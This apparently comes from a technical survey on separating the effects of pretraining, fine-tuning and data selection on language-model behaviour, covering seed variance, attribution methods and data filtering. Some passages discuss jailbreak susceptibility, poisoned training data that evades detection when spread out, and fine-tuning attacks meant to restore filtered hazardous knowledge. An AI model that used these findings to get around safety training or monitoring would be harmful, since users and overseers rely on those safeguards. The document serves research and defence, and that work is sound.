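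Fine-tuning also destroys some of what an investigator might want to observe. When Sun and Dredze fine-tuned checkpoints on classification tasks, performance on writing tasks such as summarising fell by 61.4% on average. A tendency that appears in a fine-tuned checkpoint is therefore good evidence that the base model had it, but a tendency that doesn't appear may have been lost in fine-tuning. The checkpoint experiments used one small model, and Sun and Dredze did not repeat the training with different random seeds, so small differences between neighbouring checkpoints could be due to chance.

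### Sibling routes and the full grid

Sibling routes start from one base model and differ in a later choice, so pretraining cannot explain a difference between them. If they differ only in their preference data, any gap larger than chance would produce is the stage effect of that data. Sencar and colleagues' three versions of an Islamic-ethics model were siblings of this kind. Research on sycophancy also uses this design, which is affordable because nobody has to repeat pretraining.

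The same choice might have a different effect on another base model. A full factorial design tests for this by training a model for every combination of the options. Cross-tuning two bases on two instruction datasets is the smallest such design, and it shows whether changing the dataset has the same effect on both bases. The result may not hold for a third base.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) named this method in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They used such a grid to study cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate.

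Itzhak and colleagues begin with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The possible causes are pretraining, instruction data and the randomness of fine-tuning. The effect is observed bias, meaning bias in the model's answers. Between them is latent bias, an internal pattern that the experiment doesn't measure directly. The researchers assume that pretraining acts mainly on latent bias and that randomness acts only on observed bias. They test whether instruction data creates biases or brings out existing ones. Models fine-tuned on the same instruction dataset should have similar biases if that data creates them, while models built on the same pretrained base should have similar biases if pretraining creates them.

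Their tests cover 32 biases, 30 of them from an existing benchmark with 1,000 cases for each. Every case has a neutral control prompt and a treatment prompt that invites the bias. In a test of anchoring, the control asks a quality manager what share of the testing equipment to give to a new procedure. The treatment first asks whether the manager intends to give it more than 74%. For the benchmark's biases, the score is

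$$m = \frac{k\,(a_1 - a_2)}{\max(a_1, a_2)}$$

where $a_1$ is the answer to the control, $a_2$ is the answer to the treatment, and $k$ is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score always means the bias people typically show. A model that answers 50% to the control and 70% to the treatment scores 0.29. For the other two biases, the score is the share of treatment cases in which the model picks a particular option, minus the share of control cases. All scores run from −1 to 1.

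The two base models were OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B. Both have public training data, and their official fine-tuned versions lean in opposite directions on some biases. OLMo's makers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a dataset built around conversations, and T5's makers had used Flan, a collection of over 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues trained each base model on each dataset with three random seeds, for a total of 12 models. To save money, they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

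Three of the 32 biases show how varied the results were. Each figure is an average over three seeds.

| Bias | OLMo on Tulu-2 | OLMo on Flan | T5 on Tulu-2 | T5 on Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief bias, on valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Endowment effect (overvaluing what one owns) | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Information bias (seeking facts that cannot affect the decision) | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

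Belief bias, judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, depends mainly on the base model. T5 scores about 0.3 higher than OLMo whichever dataset they are trained on, and switching datasets changes either model's score by at most 0.03. For the endowment effect, switching from Tulu-2 to Flan raises OLMo's score by 0.40 and lowers T5's by 0.12. Information bias stands out only when T5 is trained on Flan. This may not be a reliable interaction between base model and dataset, because the scores of the three T5 models trained on Tulu-2 ranged from −0.38 to 0.38.

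To judge the overall pattern, Itzhak and colleagues turned each model into a bias vector, a list of its 32 scores. A longer version had 6,000 numbers, one for each of 200 scenarios in 30 biases. They grouped the models by base, then by dataset, and measured which grouping put similar models together. Their main measure was the silhouette score:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

Here $a$ is a model's average distance from the others in its own group and $b$ is its average distance from the models in the other group. The score averaged over all models is near 1 when the groups are tight and separate, and near 0 when they overlap. For comparison, they also grouped the models at random and with k-means, an algorithm that finds groups without using information about how the models were trained.

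| Grouping | Silhouette, 32 scores | Silhouette, 6,000 scores | Average distance within groups, 32 scores | Average distance between groups, 32 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 | 1.253 | 1.267 |
| By instruction dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| K-means | 0.104 | 0.052 | 1.203 | 1.334 |

Grouping the models by base model did better than grouping them by dataset on every measure. On the longer vectors, k-means grouped all but two models by base model. Itzhak and colleagues repeated the analysis on six models that other groups had fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B, using either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a set of chatbot conversations. The silhouette score was 0.096 for grouping by base model and 0.014 for grouping by dataset.

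### Does pretraining dominate?

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. Grouping models by base consistently gives higher silhouette scores than grouping them by dataset, but all the silhouette scores are close to zero. On the 32 scores, models with different bases were about 12% further apart than models with the same base, while models with different datasets were 4% further apart than models with the same dataset. Most of the difference between any two models therefore comes from something other than their base or dataset.

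"Pretraining" also combines several differences between OLMo and T5. OLMo was trained to predict the next token, while T5 was trained to restore missing stretches of text and has a separate encoder for the input. The two were also trained on different text, and T5 is larger. The experiment cannot show whether text, objective or architecture made the difference, so it gives developers no reason to filter the text rather than change the design. The comparison of Llama 2 and Mistral helps somewhat, because those two are much more alike in objective and architecture, but the conclusion still rests on four base models, compared in pairs.

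LoRA and the reduced Flan data may have weakened the influence of instruction tuning. The fully fine-tuned T5 scores 0.50 for belief bias on valid arguments, but the LoRA versions trained on Flan average 0.10. For status-quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are, the scores are 0.86 and 0.19. Across all the biases, the LoRA averages correlated with the scores of the original fine-tuned models at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Itzhak and colleagues had checked that LoRA achieved at least 85% of the original gain on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but a model can match that gain without reproducing the original model's biases. The six outside models are the best answer to this objection because they were fully fine-tuned, although nobody controlled their training.

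Belief bias also shows why when a behaviour first appears is a separate question from what effect each training stage has on it. Neither base model showed much belief bias before fine-tuning, with OLMo scoring 0.04 on valid arguments and T5 scoring −0.03. The bias appeared with fine-tuning, and its direction depended on the base model. Latent bias in the base models would explain this, but a simpler explanation is that they were too poor at answering multiple-choice questions to show any preference. Their MMLU scores were 28.6 and 23.0, close to the 25 expected from guessing.

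Finally, the grid varied only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Vo and colleagues found that in Olmo 3, DPO and reinforcement learning after SFT raised the total share of biased choices from 35.8% to 51.5%. Their results support Itzhak's conclusion for preferences that persist after rewording, but limit it for other preferences.

### What remains when the data are identical

Every OLMo model in the grid also comes from a single pretraining run. Pretraining starts from random weights and processes the text in a random order. A number called the seed usually determines both. A run with a different seed but the same text, objective and architecture would have produced a somewhat different base model.

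Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, measured how easily different models' writing can be told apart. They had models continue the openings of a million web pages and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each continuation. For six public models with different training data, the classifier was right 85.0% of the time, against 16.7% by guessing. They then trained their own models on identical text and compared them three at a time, so guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. The classifier was right 55.6% of the time for three models of different sizes and 46.1% for three that differed only in random seed.

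Suzuki and colleagues call these traces natural fingerprints. Changing only the starting weights or only the order of the text was enough to leave one. The traces faded as training went on to a trillion tokens, and they think the traces consist mostly of differences in word frequency that are unlikely to matter in practice. After supervised fine-tuning on the same examples in the same order, models from different seeds were still identifiable 40.8% of the time. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared models' next-token probabilities directly and found that runs with different seeds first converge and then diverge. They then slowly converge again, faster in larger models and not at all in the smaller ones.

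The random seed used in pretraining can affect what a model later learns from fine-tuning. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of 5,175 cities, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each model on a new kind of geometry question, in which the cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. On questions that mixed the two groups, the models scored between 0.07 and 0.50, although their final pretraining losses were all within 5% of one another.

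Seven of those runs, each fine-tuned with 14 different seeds, mostly kept their rank, so the pretraining seed mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed. Yang and Park then crossed the starting weights of ten runs with the text orders of the same ten. A run's original score did not predict how well its starting weights or its text order would do when combined with those of another run, so neither explained the good runs on its own, and the two interacted within the pretraining stage.

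Training a poor run to reproduce a good run's internal activations raised its later score to 0.28. Training it to copy the good run's next-token predictions left the score at 0.07, although the two models' outputs became more alike. The good and poor runs therefore had hidden differences of the kind Reizinger and colleagues described. Most of this evidence comes from an artificial world, but scores also varied across ten runs of a Pythia model with 410 million weights, fine-tuned on facts about invented people. Those runs scored from 0.30 to 0.54 on questions that required combining two facts.

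A larger experiment separates the effect of the pretraining seed from that of the text, which Itzhak and colleagues could not do. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) combined 25 selections of pretraining text, three pretraining seeds and two alignment-training seeds to produce 150 models of a billion weights each, and measured how often each failed to refuse requests it should have refused. The choice of text accounted for 49% of the variance in the overall failure rate, the pretraining seed for 32% and the alignment-training seed for 19%, with wide margins of error. Which requests a model failed on depended far more on the pretraining seed than on the text. The failure patterns of two models from the same pretraining run correlated at 0.984. The correlation was 0.811 for models with the same text but different pretraining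 seeds, and 0.779 when the text differed as well.

If cognitive biases behave similarly, some of what Itzhak and colleagues attribute to pretraining is chance variation from a single run. Better training text could then lower the average level of a bias without giving developers much control over where it appears.

### Seeds and the noise floor

Any claim that a stage changed a behaviour assumes that repeating the original recipe would have given the original result. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tested this assumption by rerunning one fine-tuning recipe, changing only the random seed. The spread between runs, called the noise floor, was about twice the usual error bar, which reflects only the limited number of test questions.

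Suppose the rate at which models endorse business plans has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points across repeated runs of the same recipe. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of $4\sqrt{2}$, or about 5.7 points, so a 10-point gap between an old recipe and a new one could easily be chance. With three runs of each recipe, the difference between their averages has a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and the same gap is fairly convincing.

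The noise floor differs between behaviours, even in the same models. The three OLMo models that Itzhak and colleagues trained on Tulu-2 scored 0.45, 0.46 and 0.45 on MMLU, but −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on status-quo bias. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports a similar contrast at 3 billion weights. Training briefly on artificial strings before ordinary text raised the average score on general tests by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points in three seeds, while the effect on BLiMP, a grammar test, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. A single run would have been enough to detect the general improvement, but could have given the wrong sign for the effect on grammar.

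Fixing either the starting weights or the order of the training text removes little of the variation in final loss between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the standard deviation of the final loss over five small models was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied and 0.0072 when only the order varied. A researcher who fixes the order of the text therefore still needs several runs.

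A claim about one stage also needs repeated runs of that stage. Three fine-tuning seeds on one base model show how reliable the fine-tuning is, but they include only one pretraining run. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025) released 45 additional pretraining runs for such comparisons in *PolyPythias*, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes up to 410 million weights. Training was largely consistent across seeds, but a few runs were outliers, and a team with only one run could not tell whether it was an outlier.

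## Estimating a stage's contribution without retraining

Running several seeds for every condition makes most pretraining experiments impractical, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate a stage's contribution from the records of a single run. These can include checkpoints, the text in each batch, and gradients. A gradient lists, for each weight, how much some quantity would change if that weight increased slightly. Such an estimate describes only the run that produced the records.

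### From one update to a whole stage

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, propose the method that comes closest to estimating a stage effect directly, which they call accountability attribution. They define the effect using potential outcomes, a statistical framework in which every case has one outcome with a treatment and another without it, although only one of them ever happens. Here the treatment is a stage, $S$, and the outcome is a score for some behaviour of the finished model:

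$$\tau_S = \gamma(x, \theta_K) - \gamma(x, \theta_K^{\text{skip}})$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, and $\gamma$ is the score, such as the log-probability that the model calls a café plan excellent. $\theta_K$ is the weights after all $K$ training updates, and $\theta_K^{\text{skip}}$ is the weights the same run would have reached without the updates in $S$. This definition always omits the updates in $S$ rather than replacing them, so skipping a block of web-forum text means training on less text, with no neutral pages added in its place.

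Finding $\theta_K^{\text{skip}}$ exactly would require retraining, so Zhang and colleagues approximate it, starting with a single update, number $t$. In plain gradient descent, the update subtracts the gradient of the training loss, $g_t$, multiplied by the learning rate, $\eta_t$. Immediately afterwards, the actual run and a run that skipped the update differ by exactly that amount:

$$d_{t+1} = -\eta_t\, g_t$$

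Both runs then process the same later batches, but from different weights, so their gradients differ too. The Hessian, $H$, is a table of second derivatives that shows how the gradient changes as the weights change. Each later update, $k$, turns the gap between the runs into approximately

$$d_{k+1} \approx (I - \eta_k H_k)\, d_k$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves the gap as it was. In directions where the loss curves upwards, later training usually shrinks the gap, because both runs head for the same low point. Where the loss curves downwards, later training widens it.

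Repeating this step up to the end of training gives the final gap in weights, $d_K$. To turn it into a change in behaviour, the method takes its dot product with the gradient of the behaviour score, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The estimate for a stage is the sum over its updates:

$$\hat{\tau}_S = \sum_{t \in S} \nabla_\theta \gamma(x, \theta_K)^\top d_K^{(t)}$$

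The full version also tracks momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. Most of the computation goes into $d_K$, which does not depend on the prompt or the behaviour, so an investigator can compute it once and then estimate the stage's effect on flattery, refusals or arithmetic with one dot product each.

### A model with one weight

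Suppose a model has a single weight, $\theta$, that starts at 0. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - a)^2$, where $a$ is a target, so the gradient is $\theta - a$. With a learning rate of 0.5, every update moves $\theta$ halfway to the target. Stage one makes one update towards 1, and stage two makes one update towards 2. The behaviour is the value of $\theta$.

| Run | After stage one | Final value | Effect of what was skipped |
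|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 0.5 | 1.25 | – |
| Without stage one | 0 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Without stage two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Without either | 0 | 0 | 1.25 |

The estimator gets both separate effects right. Stage one moved $\theta$ by 0.5. The Hessian is 1, so stage two multiplies that shift by 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, leaving 0.25. Stage two moved $\theta$ by 0.75, and no later update changes that. These estimates are exact only because the curvature is constant, which is not true of a neural network.

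The separate effects add up to 1.0, but the two stages together moved $\theta$ by 1.25. Without stage one, stage two starts further from its target and moves $\theta$ by 1.0 instead of 0.75, which partly makes up for the missing stage. This is a mild form of overdetermination, with an interaction of 1.25 − 0.5 − 1.0 + 0 = −0.25. An investigator who had only the two separate effects could not calculate this interaction.

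The same thing can happen between the updates of one stage, and there it affects the estimate itself. Suppose the stage consists of ten updates towards 1. Skipping all ten lowers the final value by 0.999. Skipping any one lowers it by only 0.001, because the other nine make up most of the difference, so the estimator's sum is 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.001, ten updates barely move $\theta$, and the sum is almost right (0.00991 against a true effect of 0.00996). Adding up the effects of single updates therefore works for a short stretch of training but can fail badly once the model has had time to finish learning something.

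Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the estimator's error, but for a slightly different calculation, which propagates an update's effect only through updates outside the stage. In the one-weight model, that calculation would give the correct 1.25 for both stages together, while the plain sum gives 1.0. The bound still helps show where first-order estimates go wrong. It grows with the square of the total size of the stage's updates, and exponentially with the learning rate and the number of updates from the start of the stage to the end of training. The method should therefore be most reliable for a brief final stage, which also takes the least compute to retrain, and least reliable for early pretraining.

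### Checks against real retraining

To test the estimates, Zhang and colleagues trained several models in three stages on different data, then retrained them with one stage left out. They measured the correlation between the estimated and actual effects across test items. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the correlation averaged 0.95 over five settings, and the other results varied more.

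| Task | Model | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blonde hair in photographs | ResNet-18 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Toxic comments | Gemma 3 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Enlarged hearts in X-rays | DenseNet-121 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

Only Gemma 3, from Google, is a language model. The photograph results improve towards the end of training, as the theory predicts, but the X-ray results are worst for the last stage. DVEmb, an older method designed for individual examples, did nearly as well on the digits and slightly better on the first X-ray stage, but much worse on the last photograph stage (0.42).

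A high correlation means that the method ranks test items well, but the estimated effects may still be the wrong size. Estimates a hundred times too small, as in the ten-update example, could still correlate perfectly. This may not matter to an investigator who wants to know which prompts a stage affected most, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether preference optimisation added 3 flattering answers in a hundred or 30.

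Zhang and colleagues also used the method to look for spurious correlations, shortcuts a model learns because two things often occur together in its data. In the photographs, hair colour is correlated with gender. They divided one training run on 4,000 images into ten slices and estimated how much each slice had helped the model predict gender. Retraining without the two highest-scoring slices lowered the log-likelihood of the gender label by 0.113, or about 11% in probability. Retraining without the lowest-scoring slice raised the log-likelihood by 0.086.

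The toxicity case worked the same way. Gemma 3 trained on 5,000 public comments, and the shortcut was the link between toxicity and religious terms such as "Christian". Eight of the ten slices had positive scores for predicting the religious label, and two had negative scores. Leaving out the three highest-scoring slices made the model less likely to predict the label, and leaving out the two negative slices made it more likely. These opposite effects are reassuring because leaving out any slice might have weakened the shortcut simply by reducing training. But each slice was just a run of about ten consecutive updates, not something the developers chose. The experiment therefore shows that the method can find influential updates, but it doesn't show which of the developers' choices caused the problem.

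The largest models in a separate test of computing time were versions of Pythia with 70, 160 and 410 million weights, fine-tuned with LoRA so that at most 788,000 weights changed. For a stage of 20 updates, the correlation between the method's estimates and the results of retraining ranged from 0.87 to 0.99. Fine-tuning the largest model on 8,000 comments normally took 979 seconds. Saving the necessary records raised this to 1,049 seconds, and the attribution took another 1,497. The total of 2,546 seconds is enough for the original run and about one and a half retrainings, so at this scale the method saves time only when comparing several stages.

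None of these tests skips a language model's pretraining or preference optimisation, and Zhang and colleagues say that whether the method can be used on large models is an open question. The formulas assume gradient descent with momentum, but most language-model developers use AdamW, which scales the step for each weight separately. The method also needs a record of every update. Even an open model lineage usually includes only occasional checkpoints, and estimating the updates between them would add another approximation.

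Zhang and colleagues found a different limit when they tested the method on deliberately poisoned images. The poisoned batches stood out clearly when they contained only poisoned images. When the poisoned images were spread evenly through training, the method could no longer separate harmful batches from harmless ones. Flattering text in a shuffled pretraining corpus is probably spread out this way too, so finding it requires scores for individual documents.

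### Which examples mattered, and when

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example affected a behaviour. Its classic tool is the influence function, which gives the change in a behaviour, $\phi$, when one example, $z_i$, counts slightly more in training:

$$\text{IF}(z_i, \phi) = -\nabla\phi(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta^*)$$

The rightmost term, the gradient of the example's loss $\ell_i$, shows which way the example pushes the weights. Multiplying by the inverse Hessian gives how far the weights would move before the loss on the rest of the data balanced that push. The dot product with the gradient of $\phi$ converts the movement into a change in behaviour. Every term is evaluated at $\theta^*$, a point where training has reached the lowest total loss, so the order of the examples makes no difference.

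The one-weight model shows how much this assumption can matter. If training continued on both targets until it settled, $\theta$ would end at 1.5. Giving the target of 1 more weight would then lower $\theta$, with an influence of −0.25, and the target of 2 would have an influence of +0.25. In the actual two-update run, however, the update towards 1 raised the final value by 0.25. The influence function has the opposite sign for the target of 1 because it assumes that training on both targets converged.

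Large networks do not meet the formula's requirements. Many changes to their weights leave the loss unaffected, so the Hessian has no inverse unless researchers add a correction, as Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) explain in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. The paper uses a variant that avoids the inverse by sampling many slightly altered versions of a checkpoint and measuring whether the losses on two examples rise and fall together. If they do, training on one example helps with the other. Because this method works at any checkpoint, researchers can use it to track how influence changes during training.

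In a small network that learned the features of animals and plants, the influence of one example on another changed sign during training. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, the example of a dog helped it learn about a sparrow. Later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds, the dog example made the sparrow harder to learn. Lee and colleagues confirmed the pattern by retraining without the dog. They also removed examples for short periods and found that removal did the most damage when their measure of influence peaked.

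They found similar reversals for punctuation in Pythia. Very early in pretraining, learning one mark, such as an opening bracket, helped the model learn related marks, such as a closing bracket. As the model learned to distinguish them, learning one began to interfere with learning the others. This evidence is about grammar and text structure, and it does not establish that the influence of flattering text also reverses. If it did, a method that adds up an example's influence over all of training could give a score near zero to text that had strong but opposite effects at different times. Lee and colleagues accept that such a total may still be the right measure of the cumulative effect. But it would not help a developer much in deciding whether to move the text from early pretraining to mid-training.

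### A map of OLMo 3's training text

Influence scores for single documents are also noisy, so *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) averaged them over regions of the pretraining corpus of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. Classifiers sorted most of the corpus by 24 topics and 24 formats into 576 bins, such as social life in question-and-answer forums. The team sampled up to 10,000 documents from each bin, 5.68 million in total out of about 1.26 billion.

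They computed the gradient each document would produce in the base model and compared it with the gradients for questions from four tests. SocialIQA covers everyday social reasoning, ARC-Challenge covers scientific reasoning, and two parts of MMLU cover knowledge of social science and of science and technology. A document counts as supporting a test if its gradient points the same way as the test's gradients, and as suppressing it if its gradient points the opposite way. The question gradients came from the instruction-tuned version of the model, which follows the test format more reliably. Comparing gradients across the two versions requires an approximation, which in effect assumes that fine-tuning doesn't change the size of a pretraining document's effect.

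Social reasoning was the exception. According to the team's project page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), its profile over the 576 bins correlated with those of the other three tests at only 0.06 to 0.22, while those three correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. Literary topics, social life and customer support tended to help with SocialIQA, while documentation helped most with the other three. Knowledge of social science therefore looked more like knowledge of physics than skill in reading social situations.

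One unusual bin, text on literature in a customer-support format, strongly affects this result. It scored 16 standard deviations above average for SocialIQA but below average for the other three tests. By simple arithmetic, it accounts for about 44% of the variation in SocialIQA's profile. Leaving it out would raise the three low correlations to roughly 0.35, which is still far below the others.

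The scores are also averages per document, and the largest bin in the corpus is over 100,000 times the size of the smallest, so a rare kind of text can score highly while contributing little to the model as a whole. This is one reason to agree with Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) that the findings are not a recipe for improving social reasoning by adding literature.

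Matlin and colleagues tested the map with unlearning, which is further training to make a model forget particular documents. Within each topic, they compared forgetting the most influential documents with forgetting random ones. Across 72 such pairs, forgetting the influential documents lowered the SocialIQA score by a median of 1.6 percentage points more. The difference was only 0.2 points on each part of MMLU, and on ARC-Challenge forgetting the random documents did slightly more harm. The causal evidence is therefore good for social reasoning and weak or absent for the rest. Even for SocialIQA, unlearning documents is not equivalent to pretraining without them, since other documents could have taught the same skill. The whole project used about 37,000 hours on high-end processors, which is a small amount only in comparison with pretraining again.

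Searching for matching phrases takes much less computation. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to match phrases in the moral reasoning of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with text in the model's training data. Such matches can point to the wrong stage, because mid-training and post-training data contain explanations written in the style of an assistant. A larger share of matches there may show where the model learned to phrase its reasoning rather than where it learned the moral content.

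Attribution is easier to interpret when a comparison of checkpoints has already identified the stage that produced a behaviour. For example, *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 gave harmful responses to a set of role-play requests 39.3% of the time after SFT and 70.0% after preference training with DPO. These figures place the increase in the DPO stage, whatever the attribution method finds. The method, which compares the model's internal activations instead of its gradients, then only has to search the DPO data for the examples responsible.

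### Splits that always add up

Two further methods divide a model's output into parts that add up exactly to the whole. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) divides a prediction among the updates, training examples and weights that produced it. For each update, it follows the weights along a straight line from their old values to their new ones and adds up the changes in the prediction along the way. The final prediction equals the untrained model's prediction plus all these changes, with a separate term for weight decay. Unlike accountability attribution, the method covers AdamW.

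In the one-weight model, ExPLAIND would credit stage one with 0.5 and stage two with 0.75, which add up to the full 1.25. Shapley values have the same total but divide it into 0.375 and 0.875. Neither method gives stage one 0.25, the amount that would be lost by skipping it. ExPLAIND's 0.5 is what stage one contributed when it happened, but stage two would have supplied half of that anyway. ExPLAIND's figures are therefore a sound record of how the model was built up, but they can overstate the effect of leaving a stage out.

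With 100 points along each line, the reconstruction matched every decision of three small networks. With ten points, it matched 74.8% of the decisions of a small transformer trained on arithmetic. Eichin and colleagues also applied the method to checkpoints from the pretraining of EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion weights. They found that the outer layers did most of the learning early on, and that attention in the middle layers became more important later. Both phases fall within pretraining. The same sums could in principle compare pretraining with alignment training, but storing the weights and gradients for so many updates would be a serious obstacle.

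The Tuning Contribution, or TuCo, does not look at training at all. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measure how much fine-tuning contributes to the computation behind one response. A transformer builds its internal state in steps, with each layer adding something to what it receives. TuCo runs the fine-tuned model and, at every layer, also feeds the current state to the corresponding layer of the base model. What the base layer would add is the pretraining component (PTC), and the difference between the two layers' outputs is the fine-tuning component (FTC). The method adds up each component over the layers at the last token of the prompt and compares their sizes:

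$$\text{TuCo} = \frac{\lVert \sum_l \text{FTC}_l \rVert}{\lVert \sum_l \text{PTC}_l \rVert + \lVert \sum_l \text{FTC}_l \rVert}$$

TuCo was higher for chat than for ordinary web text, as expected. Three kinds of jailbreak (attacks designed to get round a model's safety training) lowered TuCo in seven open models. It was also lower when an attack succeeded than when it failed. Changing the size of the fine-tuning component can also alter behaviour. When Nuti and colleagues increased it by 25% in Llama 2 13B, the model's agreement with Christian beliefs rose by 24%.

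These results make TuCo a useful measure of how strongly fine-tuning is active on a given prompt, but it does not measure the effect of the fine-tuning stage, as a small calculation shows. Suppose each of a base model's two layers adds the current state to itself, so a starting state of 1 becomes 2 and then 4. Fine-tuning changes only the first layer, making it add twice the current state instead. The tuned model goes from 1 to 3 and then to 6, so skipping fine-tuning would lower the output by 2.

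TuCo's fine-tuning component is only 1, all from the first layer. The second layer adds 3 instead of 2 because it receives a larger state from the tuned layer, but its own weights have not changed, so TuCo counts the whole 3 as pretraining. The components add up to the right output, 1 + 4 + 1 = 6, and TuCo is 0.2, but half the effect of fine-tuning is counted as pretraining. TuCo also measures the size of internal changes, not their effect on the answer, so a small component could turn a refusal into compliance while a large one left the wording almost the same. Like any comparison of a base model with its released version, it treats all of alignment training as a single stage.

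## Data selection

Attribution methods can identify text that may have shaped a behaviour. Developers can then filter out documents, reweight the data to change how often the model trains on each kind of text, add synthetic documents to supply material that the web lacks, or move text to an earlier or later point in the training run.

Filtering affects factual knowledge most directly, because a model has to get any fact missing from its training data from somewhere else. The effect on conduct is harder to predict, because rudeness and flattery appear in nearly every kind of text and a model can learn them from whatever remains. Reweighting affects how readily a model produces a kind of language and, less obviously, how well it can recognise that language. Developers can also add synthetic documents that describe an AI of good character, in the hope that the assistant will resemble it. The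 timing of training data matters because later training can overwrite what a model learned earlier.

### Removing hazardous knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering pretraining data could keep a model from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. They focused mainly on open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune away a trained refusal. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. The filtered models were trained on a little of the remaining text again to reach the same total, so the experiment compares training on hazardous text with training on more ordinary text in its place.

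The filter starts with a list of terms that a language model extracted from about 24,000 biology documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, pass without further checks. A small classifier then screens the rest. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training. The strictest version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more of the terms, which was 8.4% of pretraining documents.

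The team measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless knowledge closely related to hazardous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the models trained on filtered data scored no better than chance, and they showed no apparent loss of unrelated knowledge.

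Circuit breaking, a form of alignment training that scrambles a model's internal activations on hazardous text, did about as well as filtering at first. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles soon undid it but had no effect on the filtered models. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of hazard-related papers. Circuit breaking had mostly masked the hazardous knowledge, which filtering had largely kept models from acquiring. O'Brien and colleagues add that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker, although collecting suitable text could be expensive.

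Filtering training data does not prevent grounding, in which a model uses information supplied in its prompt. Models trained on filtered data did well when the prompt included a paper's abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

The team also tried adding synthetic documents full of false biology to mid-training. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' test scores. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the test. Developers therefore cannot assume that a model will learn what they intend from synthetic documents.

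Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a few documents, but not for propensities such as rudeness, which require no precise knowledge. Their biology experiments support the claim about facts. To test the claim about propensities, they attacked models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. Those models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and they were also vulnerable to attacks that put worked examples in the prompt.

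### Toxic text and later detoxification

One of those earlier studies, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), examined how toxic pretraining text interacts with later attempts to make a model polite. The researchers trained one version of Olmo-1B on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text, and others on the same text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, which made up between 5% and 25% of the mix. They trained each version twice, with different random seeds.

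The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups. Steering means shifting the model's activations away from toxicity while it generates text.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
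| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The forum posts raise toxicity by 8.1 points in the base model but lower it by 11.4 points after DPO, an interaction of −19.5 points. A team that judged its filter by the base model alone would therefore exclude the posts and end up with a more toxic assistant. This example illustrates Raffel's doubt about designing pretraining filters separately from post-training.

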